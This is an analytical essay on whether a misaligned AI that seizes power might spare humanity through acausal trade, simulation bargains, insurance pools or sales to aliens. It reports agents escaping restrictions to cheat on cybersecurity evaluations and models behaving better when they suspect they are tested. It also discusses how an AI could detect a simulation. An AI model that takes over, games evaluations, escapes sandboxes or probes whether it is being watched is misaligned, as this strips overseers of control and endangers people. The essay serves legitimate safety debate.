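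In the trade between branches, a payer rewards an AI for sparing its makers. In multiverse-wide cooperation, the help can come from someone other than the agent you helped. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that an agent may have reason to help another who can never help it back, because other agents who could help it face a similar choice and probably reason as it does. Nobody has to check who helped whom. A reader of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which answers common objections, added that learning a lot about your partner seems useful for acausal trade but harmful for this kind of cooperation. This is probably because once you know for certain what a distant agent does, your own choice is no longer evidence about it.

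An AI that reasons like this could serve the values of many distant civilizations by sparing its makers, while using few resources, since evolved species presumably dislike the thought of being wiped out by their own machines. It is less clear what the AI would gain. It most resembles other AIs deciding whether to spare their makers, and if they do so, that doesn't produce the paperclips it values. For the AI to benefit, its choice would have to be evidence of a broader policy, under which agents of many kinds give some weight to the aims of everyone who cooperates, including aims as odd as making paperclips.

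Interest in the idea has gone up and down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it from 2017 to 2025 but says it is not currently a Center research priority.

### How much weight do the survivors have?

The price depends above all on *p*, and Soares and his critics disagreed about *p* by many orders of magnitude. Each quantum event with even odds halves the weight of the branches that need it to go a particular way. If people keep control only where 75 such events all went well, those branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares chose 75 because he takes one star to be roughly 2⁻⁷⁵ of the reachable universe. If survivors with that weight spent everything they had (*f* = 1 in the price condition), they could just about buy each doomed branch a single star, and survivors with less weight couldn't buy even that.

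Soares stressed that 2⁻⁷⁵ is only this threshold, not his estimate of how likely survival is. In one respect the threshold is too generous to the survivors, because the AI may lose far more than a star to the delay involved in sparing people. If it loses a billionth of the reachable universe, the survivors can cover that loss only up to about 30 even-odds events. If it loses a trillionth, they can cover it up to about 40.

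Soares argues that being unsure whether AI will go badly doesn't imply that *p*, the share of branches in which people keep control, is fairly large. Suppose you think it equally likely that alignment is easy, in which case people keep control in 99.9999% of branches, or very hard, in which case they do so in one branch in 10¹⁵. Your chance of a good outcome is about 50%, but the actual *p* is either nearly 1 or nearly 0. If alignment is easy, there are plenty of survivors and hardly anyone to rescue. If it is hard, as an AI that has just taken over will suspect, survivors would need to give up a million universes' worth of resources to compensate the AI for one billionth of a universe.

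Soares sees problems with relying on either close or distant survivors for rescue. The closest are the same individuals in quantum branches that split off shortly before the end. They care most about these particular victims, but they made the same mistakes with the same institutions, so almost all of them are dead too. Including branches that split off earlier adds more survivors. Fifty years is enough for quantum chance to change who gets born, and somewhere a luckier set of people may have handled AI well. But those people have a huge number of doomed populations to think about and no special reason to pick this one. Soares doubts that humans have anything like a 1% survival rate even among all the branches of the past 12,000 years.

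Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this pessimism was hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Someone in the field might believe that their life's work lowers the chance of disaster by one in 10 billion, or about 2⁻³³. Whether that person was ever born depended on quantum chance, so if they are right, a tiny nudge a few decades ago would change the weight of the surviving branches by something like one in 10 billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. A similar calculation works over ten years. A nudge that spares the same person a week of illness in a 20-year career would change that weight by about one in 10 trillion.

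This is a good argument against the extreme figure, though it has a gap that its proponents acknowledged. The person's one in 10 billion is an average over easy and hard cases, and the benefit may come entirely from cases where survival was never that unlikely. Soares replied along these lines, saying that his work is motivated by the worlds where choices can still matter. He guessed that if Earth is as doomed as it looks to him, saving it from here would take more than 75 well-chosen quantum flips, though fewer would very likely be enough if one could start 50 years ago. He said he hadn't thought about it much and didn't consider it a crux.

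Even if the critics are right, a weight of one in 10 billion lets survivors secure little. The last two rows of the table use that weight. Survivors there couldn't compensate an AI for giving up a billionth of its resources even if they spent everything they had, and compensating it for a trillionth would take 1% of everything. The critics themselves said that trading would be rough at that weight. This trade could get people through the first months of an AI's expansion only if surviving branches were considerably more common.

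### Sharing the risk with aliens

If close copies fail together, it makes sense to look for partners whose outcomes are less correlated. Greenblatt proposed something like mutual insurance among species that don't yet know how their own AI will turn out. In a simple example, three inhabited planets of equal weight each have an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover, and their inhabitants would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the others in return for sparing their makers. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's chance of being wiped out drops from 50% to 12.5%. If only one planet keeps control, it has to fund two rescues. At a billionth of its resources each, that is still far less than the thousandth it was willing to give.

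Soares objected that the planets can think a little longer before joining the insurance pool, and that some will then find they are competent and nearly safe and see no reason to share the risk with reckless ones. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who asks healthy people to join him in insuring against cancer. They might give him something, but as charity rather than insurance.

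Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten. He drew on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for a small sum. If it lands heads, she gives you a large sum, but only if she predicted that you would pay on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you money. But before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, so under updateless decision theory you should pay. A species that turns out to be competent is like someone who sees tails, and it pays because it would have wanted the agreement before it knew it was competent.

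Soares accepts this reasoning for a coin but doubts that it extends to competence. A civilization's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons, so it would struggle to evaluate the offer properly while ignoring its own competence. He thinks the pool resembles a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He also thinks capable civilizations would first insure against their own near misses, for instance by making a deal with the AI that a small group of rogues among them might have launched.

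The two also disagreed about how correlated the fates of the pool's members are. Greenblatt assumed an 85% risk of takeover, which he understood to be near Soares's view, and considered all the civilizations that look roughly as competent as humanity. He thought more than one in a thousand of them would keep control even if the underlying facts about alignment are among the worst tenth of the possibilities. According to the second row of the table, those survivors could save the rest for about a millionth of what they own. Soares answered that keeping control may be beyond every civilization at humanity's level, in which case nearly the whole pool would lose it.

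Soares restated the scheme with an allowance for the AI's terms. If members pledge a millionth of their resources, one civilization in a thousand survives, and distance, fees and competition raise the price a thousandfold, each doomed civilization gets a trillionth of a universe. At Ord's rate, that buys a delay of a little under two days. It might be enough to scan people's brains and store the scans, but to keep everyone physically alive through a month's delay, members would have to pledge about 17 times as much, or one part in 60,000.

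Another commenter thought that *p* hardly mattered, because AIs of this sort would be willing to deal with partners who might not exist. Such an AI would discount humanity's offer according to humanity's earlier apparent chance of success, perhaps 15%, and ignore the true weight of the surviving branches. This commenter guessed that some form of insurance trade gives a 30% chance of substantial human survival, if nothing that takes fewer resources has already secured it. Soares expected other influences on what happens to people to far outweigh the insurance payments.

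Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about how much credit humanity would deserve for being spared. Matolcsi suggested that humanity's own willingness to pay is evidence that others will pay too, so in a sense the decision is partly ours. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child may be right about himself, but he did almost nothing to save her. The comparison fits if the rescuers are aliens with a much more capable civilization, but it fits less well if they are humans in a nearby branch, who may have read the same arguments and made the same promises.

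### Rival bids and unknown aims

An AI that trades with distant parties would also receive offers from parties other than humans. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker turns one planet into staples. That offer is worth more than the humans' offer if the AI's branch has more weight than theirs. Matolcsi expected few serious rivals for Earth, because an AI that values planets in proportion to their number would never give up two to gain one, after allowing for weight, and few distant AIs have any special attachment to Earth.

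A month's delay would also lose the AI such a small slice of its resources that it could sell billions of slices of the same size. Other buyers would lead the AI to demand more for sparing humans only if they wanted to buy nearly everything, or wanted something done to Earth that rules out leaving people on it.

Survivors also have to know what to pay with, since AIs might want many things besides paperclips. If it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's aims, there could be about 10³⁰ kinds of AI. No civilization could give each kind ten planets, but Matolcsi pointed out that it doesn't have to. Each surviving branch can pick one kind with a quantum random number generator and pay only that kind. With *N* equally common kinds, each rules in (1 − *p*)/*N* of the branches by weight and receives *pf*/*N* in payment. The *N* cancels, leaving the original condition.

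For that to work, the dice have to match the AIs that really took over. Soares argued that they wouldn't, using the example of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. You can easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks right, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. Survivors could likewise invent plausible dead civilizations without picking any that carry significant weight. If their guesses had 50 more bits of uncertainty than reality does, only one payment in 10¹⁵ would reach an AI that exists. With *p* at 0.1, survivors who spent everything would then be offering about 10⁻¹⁶ of a universe, far too little to cover even a trillionth. Soares thought the excess could easily be 1,000 bits.

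Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question, with a panel of judges, and the two worked out their claims in private. Soares conceded before they bet, calling his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that survivors don't need to guess if they can wait for a real species nearby that is about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as their sample. Even if they do guess, an AI can't tell any better than they can whether it is real or one they invented. As long as real and invented AIs don't differ predictably, AIs as a whole control more of reality if they accept such offers, so each has reason to accept.

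The concession covers only the problem of finding the right AIs, not the price condition. Soares still holds that civilizations like humanity mostly fail together, and that the arrangement amounts to aliens buying people from the AI that conquered them, which would be simpler if the aliens lived nearby and just made an offer. He now accepts that the share of aliens who would buy out of obligation, because humanity would have done the same for them, is not vanishingly small. But he thinks many would be acting on a whim, and he expects the resulting future to be weird rather than nice, since such buyers may have their own ideas about what to do with the people they buy.

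## Could the chance of being in a simulation restrain an AI?

In a trade between branches, an AI gives something up in its own world so that its aims do better in worlds it will never see. A simulation bargain gives the AI a more ordinary motive. Suppose the survivors build convincing simulations of the moment when an AI takes over. An AI at that moment can't tell whether it is in the real world or a simulation. If it is in a simulation, the survivors are watching and will reward it in their own world for sparing the people around it. Even an AI that rejects acausal trade could find this persuasive if it thinks it is likely enough to be in a simulation.

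### From deterrence to anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson proposed the idea in 2007 on an online message board and in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence*. He wanted a way for people with no power over a rogue AI to persuade it to let them live. They would tell it that it might be living in a simulation run by a powerful friend of theirs, who would reward it for treating them well and punish it for treating them badly. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this argument, but he thought an AI might.

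In Nelson's main example, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One will succeed and the other will build a rogue AI by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds. The rogue AI cares only about its own reward signal. It scores 1 if it seizes the world and gets rid of anyone who might interfere with the signal, and 0.999 if it seizes the world but leaves people reasonable freedom.

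Suppose Alice is the competent one. Before the toss, she announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the same rogue AI in a simulation, show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it treats the simulated people well. When the rogue AI is switched on, it therefore can't tell who won. If *q* is the chance that it is in Alice's simulation, its expected reward is 1 − *q* if it treats people badly and 0.999 if it treats them well. It should treat them well if *q* is above 0.001.

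Nelson's rogue AI halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in the computer program needed to express it. The simulation explanation could be about ten bits longer than the ordinary one and still be likely enough for the plan to work. But this AI also treats any situation it can't compute as worth nothing, so the plan fails if the rogue AI can't work out what Alice's friendly AI would do.

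The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle about a human villain in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him, in a copy of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, though Elga adds that he is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender.

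In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the effect "anthropic capture". As Habdank (2026) summarizes Bostrom's version in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, an AI that has modest, easily satisfied goals and thinks it may well be in a simulation may do whatever it expects the simulators to reward. Modest goals matter because such an AI, like the rogue AI in Nelson's example, gives up almost nothing by behaving well. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also discusses giving an AI a "satiable" objective, one that it can almost fully achieve. An AI with boundless aims might ignore the possibility of a simulation because it has much more to gain if the world is real.

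### Matolcsi's simulation bargain

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* extends the idea to AIs with unbounded goals by offering them a large enough reward. Matolcsi imagines that people somewhere succeed in aligning a superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to run many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If software simulations aren't convincing enough, they can use physical planets under a false sky, where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots monitor everything.

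In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. After that it may take the rest of the universe, if there is one.

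The AI has to bind itself before it becomes much more intelligent, because a young AI may be unable to tell a good simulation from reality, while a far more capable successor might be able to. Settling space would also be a test, since any simulators would have to simulate a much larger world. So any serious attempt to find out counts as refusal. An AI in the real world will probably work out later that it is not in a simulation, but by then it will have bound itself and can no longer harm people. Matolcsi allows for the possibility that the AI may take a long time to rewrite its own goals reliably.

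Once the AI has bound itself, or refused to, the simulators reveal themselves. Matolcsi gives a rough scale of what he would pay:

| What the AI does | Payment in the simulators' world |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, minus a deduction for each person it killed while taking over |
| Also improves Earth in ways that people accept | Up to 10 more |
| Kills many people but permanently leaves some population free | 2 planets |
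| Kills everyone but runs them as conscious uploads | 2 planets |
| Refuses | At best, a computer to run on |

The deduction would not restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win. Matolcsi expects even a slightly better chance of taking over the universe would be worth far more to such an AI than a few planets.

### How likely must the simulation be?

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to lose one planet by sparing people. Let *q* be the chance that it is in a simulation. By sparing people, it gains 10 planets with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*. It comes out ahead when

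10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means that *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds, it expects to gain five planets and lose half of one. Looking for evidence first doesn't help. If the AI is in a simulation, it loses the reward by looking, so investigating is just another way of refusing.

If sparing people delayed its expansion, the AI would lose far more than a planet. Matolcsi thinks people could easily give the AI one part in 10 million of their resources to compensate it. That is again ten times the loss, using his upper limit for what a year's delay would lose, so the threshold is still 1 in 11.

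The survivors influence *q* by choosing how many simulations to run. Suppose people keep control in a thousandth of branches by weight, and AIs rule in the rest. If each surviving civilization runs 100 simulations, there are about 100 simulated takeovers for every 999 real ones, just enough to raise *q* above 1/11. At 10 planets per simulation, each surviving civilization gives up 1,000 planets, a tiny fraction of what it owns.

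Matolcsi also suggests ways to persuade an AI that considers human success very unlikely. The survivors could simulate civilizations less competent than their own, so that an AI facing incompetent people would suspect that more capable ones were running its world. They could simulate small universes, so that an AI in a small universe would suspect there was a much larger one outside. They could even tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it conclude that people almost never succeed. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust its own reasoning. He isn't sure that this last method is ethical. Greenblatt doubted that the small-universe method would work as described, because the survivors would still have to use more resources to influence AIs in worlds that make up more of reality.

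### Could the AI tell?

Soares argues that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run and is the first world in which the AI can fully explain how it came to exist. The AI could test this by making some extraordinary trades and seeing whether the stock market reacted as a market full of human brains would. It could also solve a problem that takes enormous computing power to solve but very little to check, such as factoring a huge number.

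Matolcsi accepts this as an argument against simulations built with present technology. But he assumes the simulation is run by a civilization with many galaxies and its own superintelligence. That civilization could feed the AI false readings or interfere with its thoughts, and the physics outside the simulation might be different. The AI would also have to run tests like these before binding itself, and running them would lose it the reward.

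Even after his concession about sampling, Soares thought it would be pretty hard to fool a superintelligence about where it was. If it can't be fooled, the simulators lose most of their influence. They could still hide from a real species nearby and wait for its AI to take over, much as in Matolcsi's version with physical planets. In that case the AI and the species that built it are real, and the AI is wrong only in believing that nobody else is around.

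### What would the simulators want?

Believing that it is in a simulation doesn't by itself make an AI kinder, because the AI still has to guess what the simulators will reward. Soares asked why they would reward it for sparing people rather than for pursuing its own aims well or filling space with corkscrews. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others.

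Matolcsi replies that anyone who simulates Earth just before a takeover probably has a connection to Earth. The obvious candidates are the descendants of people who kept control and the misaligned AIs that took over elsewhere. He thinks the descendants have at least as much reason as the AIs to run such simulations. If so, the AI should think the chance that its simulators are friendly to people is at least as high as the chance that people would keep control.

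One commenter tested this reasoning with pseudosuchians, the ancient reptile group that includes the ancestors of crocodiles. The commenter supposed that in the Triassic period they had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilization with a friendly AI, while humans had a 0.01% chance. Crocodile-like simulators would then outnumber human ones by 2,000 to 1, and an AI might prefer to please them. Matolcsi doubted that such simulators would care what happened on a human Earth, whereas human simulators might include people alive today, who remember being afraid for their families. This is a fair reply about who would bid for Earth, but it gives an AI little reason to be confident that nobody else is bidding for the AI's behaviour.

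The same susceptibility could make an AI dangerous, because the AIs most likely to accept Matolcsi's offer are also the most likely to accept someone else's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers AIs that only make predictions, warns that a malign superintelligence could run many simulations of such an AI to control its output. If the AI thinks its data might come from those simulations, it may predict whatever the simulators choose to make happen in them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a similar worry about AIs that seek things like reward or continued deployment. These AIs are often so easy to satisfy that outsiders might sway them with remote incentives, without breaking into the project that runs them.

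### Counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that "two can play this game". An AI that has conquered the universe can simulate its younger self too, and its simulations can be short and crude as long as they fool a young AI. Suppose people win with a small probability *p* and then run *s* simulations. If the AI wins instead, it runs *n* of its own. The human-run share of all the simulations is then about

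*ps* / (*ps* + *n*)

To keep that share to a small fraction *p*′, the AI needs to run about *sp*/*p*′ simulations. For example, if people have a one in a thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations, the AI can keep their share to 1% by running about 100,000.

Matolcsi answered that running simulations is the easy part, and that the AI would also have to outbid people for Earth, which he expected few AIs to do.

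The paperclip example supports him. If the counter-simulations offer no reward, they don't affect the AI's choice, because it gains and loses no planets in them whatever it does. It still compares 10 planets in each human-run simulation with one planet in each real takeover. To change its younger self's choice, a victorious AI would have to reward copies that refused. But it would turn its planets into paperclips anyway, so it could create an incentive only by leaving some planets unused whenever a copy complied.

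Counter-simulations are a bigger problem when the AI wants only to survive. Such an AI could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its early life and let every copy of itself live forever. Nelson listed something like this in 2007 among the ways his plan could fail. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about it, but he still expects such an AI to spare people because it would give up so little by doing so.

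### Is it a threat?

Nelson's version included punishment, which he called deterrence. Five years later, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he recognized that an AI might treat it as coercion and have a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. Soares makes the same objection to any plan that relies on giving simulated AIs a bad outcome. Giving in to threats encourages more of them, so a sound reasoner ignores them even when giving in would leave it better off in that one case.

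Matolcsi's plan is an offer to the paperclip maximizer. It expects more paperclips if it accepts, and if it refuses, it has as many as it would have had without any simulations.

It is harder to say this of his more ambitious terms for an AI that wants only to survive. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, which would protect it. It would have a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it refused. Suppose the AI thinks it is 90% likely to be in a simulation and is sure to survive if it isn't. Its chance of survival is then:

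- handing over power: 100%
- sparing people: 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%
- refusing: 10% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%

Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be glad it was created, partly so that the arrangement won't count as a threat. A copy with a 25% chance of survival may well be better off than if it had never existed. But the real AI would have existed anyway, and without the simulations it would have been certain to survive and could have kept everything. Matolcsi later agreed that these more ambitious terms would probably fail, though for another reason, which is that others could run simulations and make rival demands of the same AI.

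### Does the number of copies matter?

Soares also objected that running more simulations should not influence an AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses. Suppose people survive in a billionth of reality and simulate the AI a trillion times. Counting copies, the AI is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world. But if the survivors give each copy only a ten-thousandth of a planet, it expects a tenth of a planet for every planet it gives up, so it should refuse. Its decision should depend on the total offered across all copies, weighted by how much of reality the survivors control, as in the trade between branches. Bushnaq likewise doubted that simulations would get people a better deal than their chance of winning justifies.

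Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where Matolcsi published the proposal. He called the simulations mostly a distraction and thought the essay would be better if it presented only the acausal trade. He also warned that mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones.

Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner would ignore the number of copies, and would find a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each as attractive as one with a reward of ten million. But the first AI to take over might not be an ideal reasoner. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to spare anyone under the branch trade, but it would have one if it might be in a simulation, where sparing people causes the reward. Since the survivors give up the same total either way, he would spread the reward over many simulations to influence such AIs too. He added that survivors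 might have to run simulations anyway to predict how an AI would behave.

Simulation can also support cooperation between agents that know how their world works and are unsure only whether they are inside the simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a prisoner's dilemma before they play it for real. An agent that might be inside the simulation has a reason to cooperate, because the real players will see what it does. Matolcsi's AI would have to go much further and take seriously the idea that its whole history might be artificial.

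Matolcsi admits that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for an imaginary reward, though he guesses that such an AI would be less likely to manage a takeover. Nelson notes that people never change their behaviour in response to simulation arguments, and that powerful AIs might have the same reasons for ignoring them.

### Can anyone promise to pay?

An AI has more reason to expect a reward if people promise one in advance. In 2007 Nelson suggested an "Open Promise". People would commit to keeping a promise that a friendly AI would word later, as long as keeping it took no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources and broke no ethical rules. The promise would be worthwhile even if it only lowered the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to 49.9995%.

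By 2012 he was less confident. He thought people might no longer want to keep their promise once they were safe, or might keep a vague promise in some trivial and convenient way. The promise might also be unnecessary, because a friendly AI's own decision theory would lead it to do what was promised even if people no longer wanted it to.

Matolcsi's proposal revived the question. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, advised against promising to carry out the scheme. He thought acausal trade could be very scary, and that people should commit only to considering the argument carefully later and acting on it if it still seemed good.

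Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a commitment was possible, since nothing people do today would bind them after superintelligence arrives. He made the comparison with a child's vow to buy comic books. The small share Matolcsi was asking for did not reassure him. He argued that people today care less about extra money as they get richer because they run out of good uses for it, but that this would not be true of future people who value resources in proportion to their amount. For them, giving up a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe would mean losing about 200 galaxies that they could have filled with good lives.

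Matolcsi then weakened his promise. He said that if he lives to see humanity succeed, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was. Unless a serious and currently unknown objection appears, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, contribute a significant fraction of his own resources. He invited others to say the same, hoping that a future AI will read such statements as evidence about what civilizations like this one do. *Message to Any Future AI*, which builds on Nelson's idea, is addressed directly to such an AI. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and that because the number of simulation levels is unknown, an AI that escaped one could not be sure it had reached reality.

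These statements are weak evidence of what people will do with galaxies a million years from now. But a larger promise can make up for some of the AI's doubt, as in the trade between branches.

### The people and AIs inside

To carry out the bargain, simulators have to create worlds in which AIs seize power, some of them violently. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators do all they can to ensure that every being they create ends up glad to have existed. If possible, the people in the simulation should be actors from outside it, or figures that behave like people but feel nothing. If an AI would notice the difference, the simulators should give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

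Simulators can't avoid the problem for the AI itself. If they refused on principle to create AIs that can feel, an AI that could feel would know it was in the real world and could ignore the bargain. Matolcsi concludes that simulators would owe something even to an AI that refused the bargain.

A similar clue would remain even if the simulators created AIs that feel. An AI that would be constantly miserable until it had turned the universe into paperclips might conclude that decent simulators would never have made it. It could then kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. Matolcsi would keep the moral rule anyway, and thinks such an AI is unlikely.

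Some AIs would also want rewards that no decent person would give them. If an AI loved fox hunting, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets with robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of 10 with real foxes. He accepts that compromise may be impossible with some AIs.

Several critics asked why the survivors should reward an AI at all, when they could simulate doomed civilizations and give the people in them a good life directly. This might be simpler for somebody who only wants those people's lives to continue, but it wouldn't help somebody who wants the original people to stay alive on the original Earth.

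### Evidence from current models

There is some evidence that believing they are being tested changes how AI systems behave. Habdank cites stress tests of 16 models in which Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, first had to judge whether its situation was real. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested. In another experiment, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

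Habdank proposes building on this with "Simulation Theology", a worldview that developers would teach to an AI. In this worldview, the universe is a simulation whose makers use human lives as training data, much as engineers train robots in virtual worlds. If humanity died out or stopped producing useful data, the makers would have no reason to keep the simulation running, and the AI would end with it. The makers also see everything, so the AI can't hide its actions from them. Since forced or uniform lives would be poor training data, the AI also has a reason to leave people free as well as alive.

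The AI in Matolcsi's proposal hopes to leave the simulation with a reward. Under Simulation Theology, the AI can't leave, so it protects people to keep its own world running. This makes large rewards unnecessary, but the approach works only on an AI that wants to continue existing and accepts the worldview. Habdank acknowledges that the most misaligned systems may be the least likely to accept it, or may only pretend to. The paper proposes experiments but reports no results.

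The evidence from tests is mixed. Habdank also describes OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, largely to cheat on their tasks. Investigators found that some of them recognized this was unethical and joined in anyway. Also, a model that behaves well under observation is usually responding to developers who can retrain it or switch it off. Nobody has yet shown that an AI would give up anything it valued because of simulators whose existence it had only inferred.

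## Might an AI spare people because it expects to meet aliens?

An AI that settles space may one day meet aliens who are doing the same, and they might treat it better if it had spared the people of Earth. Because this incentive works by ordinary cause and effect, it could influence even an AI that rejects acausal trade and is sure it isn't in a simulation, as long as it thinks contact is likely enough. In the grabby aliens model, contact comes after 200 million to 2 billion years, so the AI would also have to care about the very distant future.

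The aliens might want to buy humans, or they might use the AI's treatment of humans to judge whether to trust it.

### Keeping people for sale

In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that Matolcsi's scheme amounts to a sale. In the scheme, a powerful civilization nearby hides from a young AI and gives it two stars if it leaves its makers one. The civilization could instead introduce itself, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give them another star to live around. Either way, the AI gains one star overall and its makers have one.

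The AI has to foresee the aliens' offer before it destroys what they would want to buy. But it wouldn't have to keep anyone alive, since it could sell stored scans of people's brains.

One star is far too little to offer the AI if preparing for the sale delays it at all. On Ord's figures, at least 6,000 stars move out of reach for every second an AI waits. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people only as uploads would use up a trillionth of the AI's resources, or about a billion stars, which is a fiftieth of a galaxy. If the AI values galaxies in proportion to their number and sees a 1% chance of ever finding a buyer, it would store the scans only if it expected a buyer to give at least two galaxies for them. If it had to delay for a month to keep everyone physically alive, it would want at least 25. The civilizations in the grabby aliens model end up with 100,000 galaxies or more, so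 they could give either amount. But unless buyers would give far more for living people than for scans, the AI has reason to scan everyone and let them die.

Soares thinks a sale is a better picture than simulations or trade between branches because it makes clearer who is paying and why. When people imagine rescuing the victims of some alien AI, they usually say they would give them a good life, without requiring that those aliens would have done the same for humans. Soares concludes that such a rescue would come from the rescuer's own values, not from a binding agreement, and that alien buyers may likewise do whatever they want. He therefore expects a weird future with many bidders, few of them friendly, some of whom might reshape humans to suit their own purposes. He mainly advises anyone wondering what they would experience after a takeover to expect oblivion.

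A sale also makes it hard to say who has survived. The AI could sell copies of the same person to several buyers. A copy might first wake up in an alien zoo a billion years from now, after its owners had altered its mind. If buyers care about people, the AI could also threaten them by threatening to harm people. Redwood Research mentions threats as one way dealings with aliens could lead an AI to harm humans, and expects the results to be worse than death.

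Matolcsi accepted much of Soares's view but still wanted future people to run simulations. An AI might eventually discover that there are no friendly aliens in its part of the universe. It would then have nobody to sell to, but the possibility that it is in a simulation might still restrain it.

### Would aliens want humans in particular?

A reader of the Redwood Research notes gave the alien routes, including acausal trade, a combined chance of only 5% to 10%. The reader objected that the aliens would need a very specific sort of kindness. They would have to be sad that humans no longer existed, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

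At the exchange rates above, an alien with two galaxies to spare could trade them to the AI for eight billion brain scans, or it could fill them with happy beings of its own design. If it cares about the amount of happiness and not about whose it is, it should keep the galaxies. Humans are irreplaceable only to an alien that thinks these particular people have a claim to go on living, or that wants them as specimens. A collector or historian might offer just as much as a rescuer but care less about whether the people enjoyed their new life.

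Redwood Research answers, as Matolcsi did about survivors, that a tiny fraction who care could be enough. It thinks such beings very likely exist somewhere, even if alignment is very hard. This is more reassuring about acausal trade, where the trading partners can be anywhere, than about a sale to aliens the AI meets. An expanding AI would share borders with only some of the civilizations in reach, and perhaps none of those neighbours would want humans. They might still buy people to resell to a more distant civilization that did.

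### Sparing people to look trustworthy

Aliens might judge whether an AI is safe to deal with by how it treated humans, even if they don't care about humans. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI. They suggest that treating humans well would show aliens, especially ones that evolved biologically, that the AI can be trusted, which would help both sides cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Killing people and taking their property would show other AIs that it doesn't respect property rights, making them less willing to trade with it. Living humans could also serve as ambassadors.

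*Message to Any Future AI* claims that an AI on Earth could have a reason to spare people even if no alien AI exists, as long as it thinks one might be watching.

The strength of the incentive depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. A causal decision theorist would spare people only while it expected their survival to bring it better treatment from aliens, and might get rid of them once the important meetings were over. An evidential decision theorist might take sparing its makers as evidence that its relations with aliens will go well, or take killing them as evidence that it is the ruthless sort of AI that wins. Under functional decision theory, the AI in effect also chooses how similar AIs treat their own makers, so it has a further reason to spare people if it would prefer its neighbours to be restrained AIs.

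Even a very small chance of a benefit could outweigh the cost of sparing people. Suppose sparing them gives the AI a one in a million chance of avoiding a conflict that would lose it a thousandth of its territory. On average this saves it a billionth of its resources, about 60 times what it would lose by delaying for a month. But some aliens might prefer to deal with an AI that had ruthlessly removed its makers. If that were equally likely and mattered as much, the two possibilities would cancel out.

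*Message to Any Future AI* replies that sparing people and killing them are not symmetrical choices, because only killing is irreversible. This gives an AI good reason to wait while it is unsure. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an AI with no interest in humans, accepted the point but warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". The AI would keep people only until it had worked out whether they were useful. It could also preserve most of its options by storing scans.

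A deeper problem is that sparing people might save an AI from a bad reputation without earning it a good one. A signal of good character is informative only if bad characters are less likely to send it, and even a treacherous AI can accept a month's delay to spare people. Suppose 99% of trustworthy AIs and 90% of untrustworthy ones spare their makers. An alien who learns that an AI did so should multiply the odds that it is trustworthy by only 1.1. If the AI killed them, the alien should divide those odds by 10.

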